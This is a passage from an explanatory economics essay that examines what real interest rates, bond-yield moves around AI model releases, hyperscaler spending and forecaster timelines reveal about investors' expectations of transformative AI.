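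Their method is simple. If some kind of news caused the rise, r* should have gone up around the dates when that news arrived. So they add up all the changes in r* within three-day windows around those dates and compare the sum with the total rise. They do this for three kinds of news:

- 52 fiscal events, such as the Georgia Senate runoff of January 2021, votes in Congress, and the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of what bills would cost.
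- 26 dates on which leading AI companies released major models, starting with ChatGPT.
- The scheduled meetings at which the Federal Reserve sets interest rates.

The table gives the results in basis points. The r* figures are measured from each estimate's low point. Those in the last row are measured from January 2020 and equal the paper's average daily changes multiplied by the number of days.

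| | All days | Fiscal news | AI releases | Fed meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r*, average of four models | +116 | +23 | −28 | −23 |
| r*, range across models | +96 to +147 | +17 to +34 | −35 to −23 | −39 to −6 |
| Ten-year TIPS yield | about +155 | +26 | −97 | −117 |

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise in r*, a share that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Christensen and Rudebusch chose their fiscal events generously, so they think the true share is more likely to be lower than higher. r* fell around AI releases in all four models, and three of the four declines are significant at the 10% level. It also fell around Fed meetings. If we ignore days that fall in more than one window, r* must have risen by about 144 basis points on all the other days, more than the entire rise. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

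Before 2020, almost all of the fall in long-term real rates happened around Fed meetings, perhaps because investors used the meetings to reassess the economy. If they still did, news about AI or deficits might affect yields only when the Fed next met. But since 2020, yields have fallen around meetings and risen the rest of the time, so a reaction to AI news delayed until Fed meetings can't explain the rise either.

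These results count against the idea that AI releases persuaded investors to expect explosive growth. They are less informative about the other explanations, for three reasons.

Much of the news relevant to yields arrives on days other than AI model release dates. Hyperscalers usually reveal how much they will spend on data centres when they report earnings. Inflation surprises come when the government publishes price data, and investors may work out what the Fed will do long before it meets. Christensen and Rudebusch themselves mention earnings calls, rumours and gradual adoption as ways in which beliefs about AI could spread without moving yields on release dates.

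r* also leaves out the term premium, which should include a good part of the effect of deficits. When the government sells more long-term bonds, investors may want a higher return for holding them even if they expect the same short-term rates. The paper's own figures are weak evidence of this. The real yield on a five-year loan starting five years ahead rose by about 70 basis points in the fiscal windows, roughly a third of its total rise, although this isn't statistically significant either. Gomez-Cram, Kung and Lustig, using a similar method, found that fiscal news raised the ten-year TIPS yield by about half a point between February 2020 and October 2023. So deficits could explain more than one fifth of the rise in actual yields, which are what people use to infer AI timelines.

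The last reason is that the data stop on 30 September 2025. The ten-year real yield has risen by about one percentage point since then, and nobody has yet published the same test for the months that include the Iran war and most of the hyperscalers' borrowing.

Christensen and Rudebusch suspect global causes, because r* seems to have risen in many countries. Asian exporters and oil producers may be buying fewer Western bonds as trade and finance split along political lines. Investors who lost money in the inflation after the pandemic may want more compensation for holding government debt, and the switch to cleaner energy requires a lot of investment. All three explanations are plausible, but the global pattern doesn't rule out the domestic ones, because many rich countries have large deficits and American data centres compete for savings worldwide.

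### What central bankers expect from AI

Fed officials disagree about whether AI should raise r* at all. Barr expects it to. In a February 2026 speech quoted by Christensen and Rudebusch, he said that higher productivity had already led him to raise his long-term estimate modestly in 2025. His reasoning is close to the original argument, but it concerns much smaller changes in growth.

Warsh and Miran think AI leaves room for lower real rates. They expect AI to make production cheaper regardless of what happens to demand, and Warsh calls it "structurally disinflationary".

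Much of the disagreement is about whether spending or capacity grows first. Suppose AI will let the economy produce 3% more next year. If firms and households want to spend 4% more because they expect still better years ahead, the Fed has to raise real rates to restrain spending. If they want to spend only 1% more, because they don't foresee the growth or fear for their jobs, the Fed has to cut rates to avoid a slump. Barr expects something like the first case, while Warsh and Miran expect something like the second.

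The second case is easier to believe for a few years than for 30, because people would have to keep being surprised by their rising incomes, or the gains would have to keep going to people who don't spend them. The policy rate could also be lower in the late 2020s and higher in the 2030s, so Warsh and Miran could be right about what the Fed should do now even if the 30-year yield doesn't fall. Neither view describes what is happening now, since the Fed under Warsh is expected to raise rates because of inflation.

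The same group also disagrees about deficits. Christopher Waller warned in 2024 that the US was on an unsustainable fiscal path that would raise r*, while Miran argued in 2025 that recent fiscal policy, and higher tariffs in particular, was pushing it strongly down.

The BIS has tried to fit these possibilities into one model, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks and workers spend more of their income than the owners of capital do. It considers four scenarios:

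| Scenario | Growth | Natural rate |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed amount | Higher |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Higher |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below its old trend | Rises, then falls below its old level |

The demand bottleneck is the new element. Workers who lose their jobs to AI buy less. Eventually firms see that there won't be enough buyers for what another round of automation would produce, so they stop investing in it. Growth then slows, even though the technology would allow more automation. How likely this is depends on things nobody can measure yet, including how much AI companies' profits rely on consumer spending, how fast competition erodes those profits, and how soon AI products and data centres become obsolete.

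In three of the four scenarios, including the one that ends in stagnation, the natural rate rises at first, so a rise in real rates today is poor evidence for any one of them. The BIS also uses "transformative" for something much milder than the benchmark in this debate. In its charts, trend growth is no higher than about 5% a year until 2060, and the natural rate is no higher than about 2% in 2040. Changes of that size would be very hard to distinguish from the effects of a war, a large deficit and a central bank that is raising rates.

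## Event studies: how yields move when new AI models are released

War, deficits and monetary policy all affect the level of bond yields, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate. Andrews and Farboodi instead look at how yields change around the release of new AI models. If investors learn something about AI from a release, long-term yields should move, and on the basic argument good news should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fall, and that they fall most when the news is good.

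An event study measures changes in investors' beliefs about AI, not how likely they think AI is. Suppose a 30-year bond becomes worthless if AI arrives before it matures. Its yield falls by ten basis points if investors lower the chance of AI within 30 years from 50% to 48.5%, but also if they lower it from 10% to 7.3%.

### Thirty releases with overlapping windows

The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its flagship model. Andrews and Farboodi picked these labs using the Arena leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. Each of the four had a model in the top ten in more than 60% of the snapshots checked, while the next lab, Meta, had one in 36%.

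Traders learn what a new AI model can do gradually, whereas they all see an inflation report at the same minute. Some outside testers get the model early, and everyone else needs time to find out what it can do. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use long windows, from 15 or 30 trading days before a release to the same number after it. On average, yields fall by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and they are still lower six weeks after the release.

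Windows this long overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 days each add up to 1,830 trading days, but the whole sample has only about 800. A simple average would count the same fall several times, so the main analysis uses a regression:

change in yield on day t = sum over all releases of α_j + noise

The index j is the number of days since a given release, and is negative before it. On a day that comes five days after one release and ten days before another, the predicted change is α₅ + α₋₁₀. Adding up the α's across the window gives the total change around a typical release. The method works properly only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up. Andrews and Farboodi concede that it is imperfect but prefer it to ignoring the overlap.

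### What the p-values mean

Yields move every day for many reasons, so some falls around release dates could be luck. To check, Andrews and Farboodi draw 30 random trading days, with the same number in each calendar year as in the real list of release dates, and run the same regression on them. They repeat this 5,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of random lists that give a result at least as extreme as the real one, doubled because yields could have moved in either direction.

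With a dozen combinations of bond type and maturity tested, one may well look unusual by chance. The corrected p-value allows for this and comes from comparing the most extreme result in the real data with the most extreme result in each random list. It is 0.039 for the 15-day window, so if releases had no connection with yields, and their dates were random within each year, a result this extreme would turn up about 4% of the time. For the 30-day window it is 0.132, which is not significant by the usual standards.

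The probability that an effect with a p-value of 0.039 is real can be well below 96%, because it also depends on how many similar hypotheses are true and how often the test detects the true ones. Suppose 20 out of 100 such hypotheses are true and the test detects half of them, or 10. At the usual 5% threshold, it also flags 4 of the 80 false ones, so 4 of the 14 positive results are wrong.

The random lists don't account for the possibility that labs time their releases in response to each other. A different test keeps the real release dates and shifts the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test needs a lot of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop the eight most recent releases. The table gives the corrected p-values from both tests.

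| | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 releases with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 releases with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Doubling the smaller of the two windows' p-values gives a single p-value for both. For the test using all 30 releases and random dates, the result is 0.078, which is suggestive evidence that yields fell around releases in general. Most of the statistical evidence comes from splitting the releases into good and bad news.

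### The split by Metaculus forecasts

A release can disappoint people as well as impress them, so Andrews and Farboodi classify each one using a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about when the first general AI system will arrive. The system has to pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge benchmarks. If the median forecast date moved earlier in the 15 trading days either side of a release, they count the release as good news about the speed of progress. The date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13.

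Yields fell significantly around the 17 good-news releases and didn't change significantly around the other 13. This doesn't prove that the two groups differ, because a group of 13 may be too small to show a significant change. A more direct test ranks all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then compares the rankings. With the 15-day window, yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved closer by a larger amount. The correlation is about 0.6 for both 20-year Treasury bonds and ten-year TIPS, with a corrected p-value of 0.003.

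This p-value is probably too low. The ranking test treats the releases as 30 separate observations, but five of them came between 30 January and 27 February 2025, so their windows mostly overlap. With the 30-day window, the correlation is much weaker and the p-value rises to 0.441.

Yields fall on good news but don't rise on bad news, which is also odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. The probability on another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the others. But that probability was above 95% from the autumn of 2023, so the comparison depends almost entirely on a few early releases.

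### How much beliefs would have to change

Andrews and Farboodi use a version of the Euler equation to infer changes in belief from the fall in yields. They look at the interest rates that TIPS yields imply for years 11 to 20. In their model, lower expected growth reduces all of these rates equally, as does a lower annual chance of extinction or a post-scarcity economy. More uncertainty about AI's effect on growth would reduce the later rates by more than the earlier ones, because the uncertainty compounds.

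The rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release with almost no tilt, which leaves two simple readings:

- Investors expect less growth. With η = 2, expected consumption growth falls by 0.098 / 2 = 0.049 percentage points a year.
- Investors think extreme outcomes are less likely. The annual probability falls by 0.098 percentage points.

A mixture of the two would also fit. The numbers are small for each release, but over 30 releases they add up to 1.47 points of annual growth or 2.93 points of annual probability. An annual probability of 2.93% is a 59% chance within 30 years. If nothing else had changed their minds, investors would have needed to start with at least that probability in November 2022, when the 30-year real yield was only 1.6%.

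These totals are too high because the calculation uses simple averages and counts some days several times. The average trading day falls into about 2.3 of the long windows. Dividing the totals by 2.3 leaves roughly 0.6 percentage points of growth or 1.3 percentage points of annual probability, which is still a lot. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and take this as a reason to look at other explanations.

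### From "no" to "perhaps"

In the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI*, from July 2025, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) took the simple model more at face value. They concluded that releases had led investors to expect meaningfully less growth, to worry less about extinction, or both. In the September 2025 version, they used median changes around 15 releases in 2023 and 2024, including some by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They estimated that the annual probability of an extreme outcome fell by 0.208 percentage points per release, about twice the current estimate.

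By then the paper had been retitled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Marginal Revolution answered "No" above a quotation of Andrews and Farboodi's abstract. MIT FutureTech's workshop summary, *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, has a similar conclusion under the heading "Markets are not predicting imminent transformative AI". Andrews and Farboodi (2025) wrote in an October column for Project Syndicate that investors seemed to take AI's economic potential seriously but were unconvinced that it would bring sustained or widespread growth.

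A fall in yields after a model release doesn't show that investors dismiss extreme AI outcomes, because it doesn't show how likely they thought those outcomes were afterward. If yields fell because investors thought extreme outcomes had become less likely, they must have given those outcomes some probability beforehand. A ten-basis-point fall in a 30-year yield would need a starting probability of at least 3%.

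The July 2026 version is more careful. It suggests that investors "may take seriously" the possibility of transformative AI, and gives much more space to models in which good news about AI lowers yields. However, an investor who lowers expected growth from 2% to 1.95% might see AI as a fairly ordinary technology.

The direction of the result surprised Andrews, which makes it less likely that the two economists went looking for it. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews recalls having thought that growth expectations might rise. (The article also reports that bond prices fell around releases. It was yields that fell, so prices rose.)

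### Weak points

The most awkward problem is that yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) gives day-by-day estimates for a similar list of 24 proprietary models. The 30-year Treasury yield fell by 17.6 basis points over the whole window, but 12.2 of those came before the release day and only about one on the day itself.

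Andrews and Farboodi attribute the early falls to leaks. The evaluator METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release, and the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in advance. But a few testers are unlikely to have moved the Treasury market this much, and rumours that circulate for months wouldn't make yields fall in these particular weeks. Some of the effect may still come from the releases. In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi tried windows of only five trading days on either side of a release and found a fall in the 30-year Treasury yield, with a p-value of 0.064.

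With so few events, other news that moved yields is a serious concern. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into government bonds. Three more releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, when yields were falling quickly because investors had begun to expect interest rate cuts. These four dates are a large part of the early sample. In the September 2025 version, the results were larger for 2023 alone than for 2023 and 2024 together, and the 2024 results were no longer significant by the end of the window.

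Andrews and Farboodi ran several checks on the good-news releases:

- **Leaving out dates.** The result survives without any single date, at least at some horizons. Without certain pairs or trios, yields still fall but the result loses significance.
- **Controlling for other news.** They add measures of economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. The falls remain significant at longer maturities.
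- **Comparing with other events.** They draw the random dates from Fed meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions or the days of major economic reports. The falls at long maturities still stand out, so a tendency to release models around such events wouldn't explain them.
- **Splitting the sample by period.** Yields fall around good news up to the end of 2023, in 2024 and in 2025, although each period has too few events for much precision.

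The 2025 result is the most reassuring of these, since more than half of the releases are from that year and seven came after the first version of the paper. However, the newer sample includes the tariff announcements made after 2024. The September 2025 version stopped at the end of 2024 partly to avoid them.

None of these checks covers all the choices the researchers made. The corrected p-values account for the number of maturities but not for the choice of labs or forecasting question. In the September 2025 version, forecast dates for an easier milestone, "weakly general" AI, moved closer around releases, while forecasts on the harder question that now defines good news didn't clearly move on average. That version also found that yields moved by ordinary amounts around releases but fell unusually often. Andrews and Farboodi had expected the opposite pattern if releases brought real news.

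### Open and closed models

All four labs in the main sample keep their flagship models closed, or proprietary. Many other labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Björkegren added these, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and models from the French lab Mistral. The expanded sample covers 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The regression is much like the one in the July 2026 paper, with windows of 15 trading days on either side of each release, but it estimates separate effects for open and closed models and allows for a general trend in yields.

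The table shows the estimated change over the whole window, in basis points.

| | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 30-year Treasury | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |
| Ten-year TIPS | −12.4 | +6.5 | 18.9 |
| 30-year TIPS | −9.6 | +6.8 | 16.4 |
| Corporate bonds over 15 years | −14.6 | +16.2 | 30.8 |

Depending on which of the last five days of the window is used as the endpoint, the 30-year Treasury yield falls by 13 to 18 basis points after closed releases and rises by 11 to 15 after open ones. When Björkegren pools all 47 releases, the effect is close to zero.

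All the differences in the table are significant at the 5% level, but the rises after open releases are less certain, with p-values of 0.06 for the 30-year Treasury yield and 0.17 for the 30-year TIPS yield. The fall after closed releases and the gap between the two groups hold up better across Björkegren's robustness checks. Only about half of the movement in 30-year Treasury yields appears in TIPS yields. Much of the rest seems to be a change in expected inflation, which matters less for the argument about real rates.

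Open models also tend to be weaker, and more of them are Chinese, but neither fact explains the gap. Yield changes don't differ clearly by a model's Arena score or its distance from the best model at the time. Among open models, they don't differ clearly by whether a Chinese lab made the model. They also don't differ clearly by whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later, which is a bigger problem for Andrews and Farboodi. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, bringing it to 44 dates, yields still fell around good news, but the result was less statistically significant.

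There are good reasons to doubt that the releases caused all of these yield changes. Taken literally, the estimates imply that 24 closed releases lowered the 30-year Treasury yield by about 4.2 percentage points in under three years, and that 23 open ones raised it by about 2.9. Long-term yields averaged only about 4.25% in 2023 and 2024. The two effects also aren't independent. Nearly every trading day falls within the window around some release, so if yields dropped around closed releases and still rose over the period, they had to rise on other days, many of which were close to an open release.

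### Which explanations the data count against

The simplest version of the argument fits the evidence poorly. If good news about AI mainly made investors expect a boom that everyone would share, or led firms to borrow more for data centres, yields should have risen. Both effects may exist, but something else must outweigh them around releases.

Greater uncertainty about growth isn't a promising explanation either, because it should have lowered more distant interest rates by more than nearer ones, and it didn't. This reasoning assumes that uncertainty follows a bell curve, so it is little evidence against an explanation based on a small chance that AI ruins bondholders.

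A lower chance of extinction or post-scarcity can't fully explain the rise in bond prices, because ordinary long-dated Treasury bonds gained more than TIPS of the same maturity. Both would be worthless in either scenario, so a change in the probability of these scenarios should affect both prices in the same proportion. The larger gain in ordinary Treasury bonds suggests that expected inflation also fell.

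Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that AI makes government debt safer by improving the budget. Andrews and Farboodi tested this with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if the US government defaults. If good news made default less likely, this insurance should have become cheaper. Its price stayed close to the average for random dates, apart from some movement early in the window. Corporate bond yields don't support the argument either. If good news made government debt safer while companies stayed equally risky, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened. Instead, it narrowed slightly, though not significantly, around good news and widened around bad news.

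These tests are good evidence against the idea that lower default risk alone explains the fall in yields. They are weaker evidence against the full fiscal argument, which attributes most of the fall to lower expected inflation and a lower term premium. Neither of those changes would make default insurance cheaper, and both would lower corporate yields along with Treasury yields. The insurance also covers only five years, while the budget gains would come over decades. Björkegren's results are a separate problem for the fiscal argument, because growth from open models should also raise tax revenue.

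Economic models in which AI mostly benefits the owners of capital better fit the difference in how yields move after open and closed AI models are released. Progress in closed models plausibly brings more profit to a few companies than progress in open models, which spreads the gains. This concentration of profit would lower yields after closed releases if bond buyers fear being left behind, as in Maresca's 2026 paper, or if rich owners save more, as in Caballero's.

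Share prices don't clearly support either model. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved around model releases as they did around random dates, even when the news was good. Björkegren found signs that large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates are imprecise and the pattern weakens in the full sample. The lack of a clear rise is more of a problem for Caballero's model, in which owners save more because they have become richer. In Maresca's model, investors also demand a much higher return on shares, which can hold share prices down even as expected profits rise.

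## Whether bond prices can carry this information

The level of bond yields and their moves around AI releases are evidence about AI only if investors with a view on AI trade bonds based on that view. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish expect them to, because anyone who knows that bonds are overpriced can make money by betting against them. Critics of the original post doubted that such a bet would be profitable, and that the people who want to make it have enough money to move the price.

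### The trade

A trader who thinks long-term yields are too low can sell bonds short. She borrows a bond, sells it, and later buys it back to return to the lender. In the earlier example, a 30-year zero-coupon bond costs $40.66 when investors are sure that AI won't arrive and $20.40 when they give it a 50% chance of arriving in year 10. If she sells before investors change their minds and buys back afterwards, she gains $20.26, about half the original price.

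Chow and colleagues listed several funds through which ordinary investors could make this bet. They estimated that a three-point rise in rates would cut the value of one fund of long-term TIPS by 60%. The true figure is closer to 45%, because each further percentage loss applies to an already lower price, but a fall of that size would still make shorting the fund a very good trade. At least one prominent AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, had written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds.

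The bet against long-term bonds has done well so far. The 30-year real yield rose from 1.42% in January 2023 to about 3.0% in August 2026, which would have cut the inflation-adjusted value of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about 30%. But deficits, inflation and data-centre borrowing may explain all of that rise, so the short sellers may have profited for reasons other than the one they bet on.

Traders who bet on higher real rates could also have lost money for years. The 30-year real yield fell from 2.16% in February 2010 to −0.44% in November 2021, and over that period a zero-coupon bond would have roughly doubled in price after inflation. A trader who shorted the bond in 2010 because she expected AI in the 2030s would have lost more than she sold it for. Her broker would have demanded more collateral long before then, and closed her position if she couldn't provide it.

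Waiting also costs money. One reader who priced the trade in 2023 found that borrowing shares in a long-term TIPS fund cost between 4% and 6.4% a year. At 5%, the fees would use up the $20.26 in about ten years. Large institutions can short ordinary Treasury bonds much more cheaply, but they also have clients who leave after a few bad years. Economists call such obstacles, which stop well-informed traders from correcting a wrong price, limits to arbitrage.

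### When the profit arrives

However patient she is, a trader betting against bonds needs their price to fall while money still matters to her. One reply to the post illustrated this with an imaginary machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever owns the machine on the last day before it pays gains nothing, because by the time it does she is either dead or so rich that $100 is irrelevant. So nobody should buy it on that last day, nobody who foresees this should buy it the day before, and so on back to the present.

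On this view, a trader who bets on short timelines ties up her capital until it is worthless. She can profit only if many other people come to share her belief early enough for her to enjoy the money, so she is betting on what other people will believe about AI.

This reasoning works for sudden extinction but not for growth of 30% a year, which makes money less valuable only gradually. With η = 1, an extra dollar is still worth 74% as much after one year of such growth, and 22% as much after five years. The bond's price should fall much faster. Suppose nobody else foresees AI and the boom starts in year 10, when the bond has 20 years left. Its price should drop from about $55 to about 20 cents once investors realise the growth will last. The short seller then collects almost the entire price while the money is still useful to her, even though nobody agreed with her beforehand.

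| How investors find out | When the bond price falls | Value of an extra dollar at that time |
|---|---|---|
| They come to expect AI years in advance | Years before AI arrives | Unchanged |
| They recognise the boom after one year | One year into the boom | 74% |
| They recognise the boom after five years | Five years into the boom | 22% |
| They see extinction coming a month ahead | In the last month | Very little |
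| Extinction comes without warning | Never | Nothing |

The middle rows assume that brokers still honour their contracts during the boom, and that AI doesn't make everyone extremely rich overnight. The critics' argument would apply to a sudden jump to a post-scarcity economy, but that is much more extreme than the benchmark scenario in this debate.

Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection in the last row. They replied that anyone who refuses to bet for this reason must believe both that AI will take over practically overnight and that the forces pushing markets towards efficiency are weak. The first requirement seems too strict, because a few weeks of warning would be long enough for bond prices to collapse but too short for investors to buy much with their profits.

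### Borrowing instead of betting

Chow and colleagues have a better reply, which is that people who expect AI soon can simply borrow and spend the money now. This pays even if nobody else ever changes their mind. Suppose someone who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving in year 10 could borrow $40.66 in exchange for a promise to pay $100 in year 30. That promise costs her only $20.40 in today's terms, because she will probably not miss the money if AI arrives. She gains the same $20.26 as the short seller. (The short seller can't get it this way, because her broker keeps the proceeds of the sale as collateral.)

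The loans people can actually get are less attractive. For most households the nearest equivalent is a mortgage, and the borrower makes a large share of the payments before year 10. On the same assumptions, each $100 borrowed through a 30-year mortgage at a real rate of 3% costs the borrower about $78 in today's terms, and borrowing stops being worthwhile at a real rate of about 5%. Few lenders offer large long-term loans without collateral, partly because some borrowers know they won't be around to repay.

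The gain from borrowing also shrinks as a person borrows more. Suppose a woman has $2.5 million to spend over 50 years, earns no interest and would normally spend $50,000 a year. She then learns that there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. With η = 1, her best plan is to spend about $91,000 a year until then and, if the world survives, about $45,000 a year afterwards. Her spending rises by more than 80% at first, but the new plan is only as good for her as spending 3% more every year under the old one. Many people wouldn't rearrange their finances for a gain that small.

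In the extinction case, interest rates would rise only if a huge number of people saved less and spent more. The world saves between a quarter and a third of its output, or very roughly $30 trillion a year. Reducing that by 1% would take ten million households each spending an extra $30,000 a year. No billionaire can consume enough to make a difference, so long-term rates in this case reflect the beliefs of the world's savers as a whole more than those of the best-informed investors.

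### How much money holds the view

The post's defenders object to the word "poll" because the traders who know most have the most to gain from trading, so they should determine the price even if they are few. Chow and colleagues give two examples. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the stock market seems to have identified the responsible contractor before any definitive information was public. When the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461% while those of producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian inferred from this that the bomb contained lithium, and his employer, the RAND Corporation, suppressed his paper on it.

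Both are impressive, but they involve small companies whose share prices a few informed buyers could move, and those buyers could expect to be paid while money was still useful. There are also counterexamples. The S&P 500 reached a record on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China had locked down Wuhan. After the American election later that year, betting odds still implied that Donald Trump had a chance of overturning the result, although well-informed bettors were making a lot of money by betting against it. Defenders of the post pointed out that some of those betting markets had strict limits on stakes and that government bond markets are much bigger. But the same mispricing appeared in cryptocurrency markets without such limits, and a bigger market also takes more money to correct.

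Another reply is that prices can change without any trading. If everyone reads the same news and draws the same conclusion, investors will refuse to pay the old price for bonds. That is true, but it assumes that investors agree. When most of them disagree with a minority, they are happy to buy the bonds the minority sells.

Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as, crudely, a wealth-weighted average of investors' views. This is exactly right for investors with η = 1 who can bet freely with each other, in the sense that the bond's price is the same as if everyone held the wealth-weighted average probability. The table applies the bound from the theory section to a case where one group is 90% sure that AI will make a 30-year bond worthless and everyone else thinks there is no chance of that.

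| Share of wealth held by believers | Average probability | Largest possible rise in the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.6 basis points |
| 2% | 1.8% | 6 basis points |
| 10% | 9% | 31 basis points |
| 50% | 45% | 2.0 percentage points |

The top row corresponds to about $1 trillion of the world's roughly $500 trillion in assets. In 2023, one investor with short timelines guessed that people who would act on such a view held even less. He also said that he and others with short timelines were mostly buying shares in AI companies, because these offered better returns than a bet on interest rates. So beliefs about AI should affect Nvidia's share price well before they affect Treasury bond prices.

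A group that keeps being right will get richer and gain influence over prices. This could happen quite quickly if AI shares do well, but not through bets that pay only at the end of the world.

### Who gets paid for being right

A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's appendix on share prices raised a related problem. Investment funds pay analysts to find out which companies will do well, but nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. If a catastrophe were obviously coming, some financial advisers might tell clients to spend their money, but nobody would notice the difference between 1% and 10%.

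If investors raised their estimate of the chance of extinction within 30 years from 1% to 10%, the yield on 30-year bonds should rise by about 0.3 percentage points. But a fund manager who avoids long-term bonds for this reason can never show clients better results for it. Clients can compare results only if the world survives, and in that case the managers who ignored the risk will have done at least as well. Competition between managers therefore can't reward good estimates of extinction risk, however much money is at stake.

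Growth is different because banks and funds already pay people to forecast it, and they can profit when the forecasts are right. Central banks now build models of transformative AI, so the criticism that financial analysts hardly ever mention it, which was fair in 2023, no longer holds. Jonathan Wachter, one of the two economists who wrote the paper on AI investment, works at the hedge fund Point72.

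A boom would also affect rates through firms' demand for loans, even if households didn't understand what was happening. Low long-term yields are therefore decent evidence that investors with a lot of money don't expect 30% growth in the next ten years, subject to the earlier caveat about bond buyers who fear being left behind. They are poor evidence about extinction, because investors could ignore a real risk indefinitely and the bond market wouldn't correct them until the general public became frightened enough to stop saving.

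In both cases, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge, any test of whether a market is efficient also tests the model that predicts the correct price. If rates stay low until AI arrives, economists could blame inattentive investors or a faulty theory of interest rates, and the yields alone wouldn't show which explanation is right.

### What AI companies' spending implies

The companies that build data centres have a much stronger incentive than bond investors to think about AI. Wachter and Wachter work out how productive their executives must expect it to be. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, that was just enough to maintain $620 billion of capital. Actual and forecast spending for 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. After allowing for wear, this is enough to multiply their capital by

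(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

In the model, a firm's best level of capital is proportional to its productivity, so the spending breaks even only if productivity in the AI sector also rises by a factor of 2.7. That alone would add about 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. With both jumps, GDP ends up 58% higher. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so the upper end of the range is weak evidence of what executives believe.

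Wachter and Wachter's figure of 7% for long-run growth comes mainly from share prices. The S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06% in May 2026. They assume that investors require a real return of about 8%, which is the 2.7% yield on 30-year TIPS plus an equity premium of 5%. Dividends then have to grow by about 7% a year to make up the difference. If the premium were 3%, the same calculation would give less than 5%. Companies also buy back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than the economy, so 7% is probably too high an estimate of the economic growth shareholders expect.

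None of this has to contradict the bond market. The TIPS yield is one of the inputs, and the predicted effect on the safe rate depends heavily on investors' risk aversion. Once AI dominates the economy in the model, the safe rate is about two percentage points higher than without AI if risk aversion is 1, half a point higher if it is 3, and less than a tenth of a point higher if it is 6. Bond investors could therefore share the executives' optimism without raising yields much.

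The executives may also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, and the possibility that each company is investing as if it will win a race that only one of them can win. When they repeat the calculation for each company, they find that Amazon's productivity would need to double and Oracle's would need to increase sixfold. Spending on this scale is good evidence that some very well-informed people expect AI to be hugely profitable. It is much weaker evidence about economy-wide growth, and it isn't evidence that the companies' lenders agree, since lenders only need the companies to stay solvent.

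### Forecasters and their track records

Metaculus forecasters have shortened their AI timelines much more than bond investors have. According to Wachter and Wachter, the forecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence fell from about 2060 to about 2028 in the four years to March 2026, and they gave a 75% chance of it arriving by 2031. If bond investors saw a 75% chance of 30% growth starting by 2031, the ten-year real yield would be above 11% under the earlier example's assumptions, compared with the actual yield of 2.9% at the beginning of December.

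Investors clearly don't share that combination of beliefs, but they could still agree with Metaculus about the date. The Metaculus question is about whether an AI system can pass a set of tests, and a system could pass them years before it had much effect on GDP. Chow and colleagues trust markets more than Metaculus because Metaculus users don't have money at stake. But Metaculus scores its users on this specific question, while bond traders can succeed without ever considering it.

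The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI even sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was doing more of the work.

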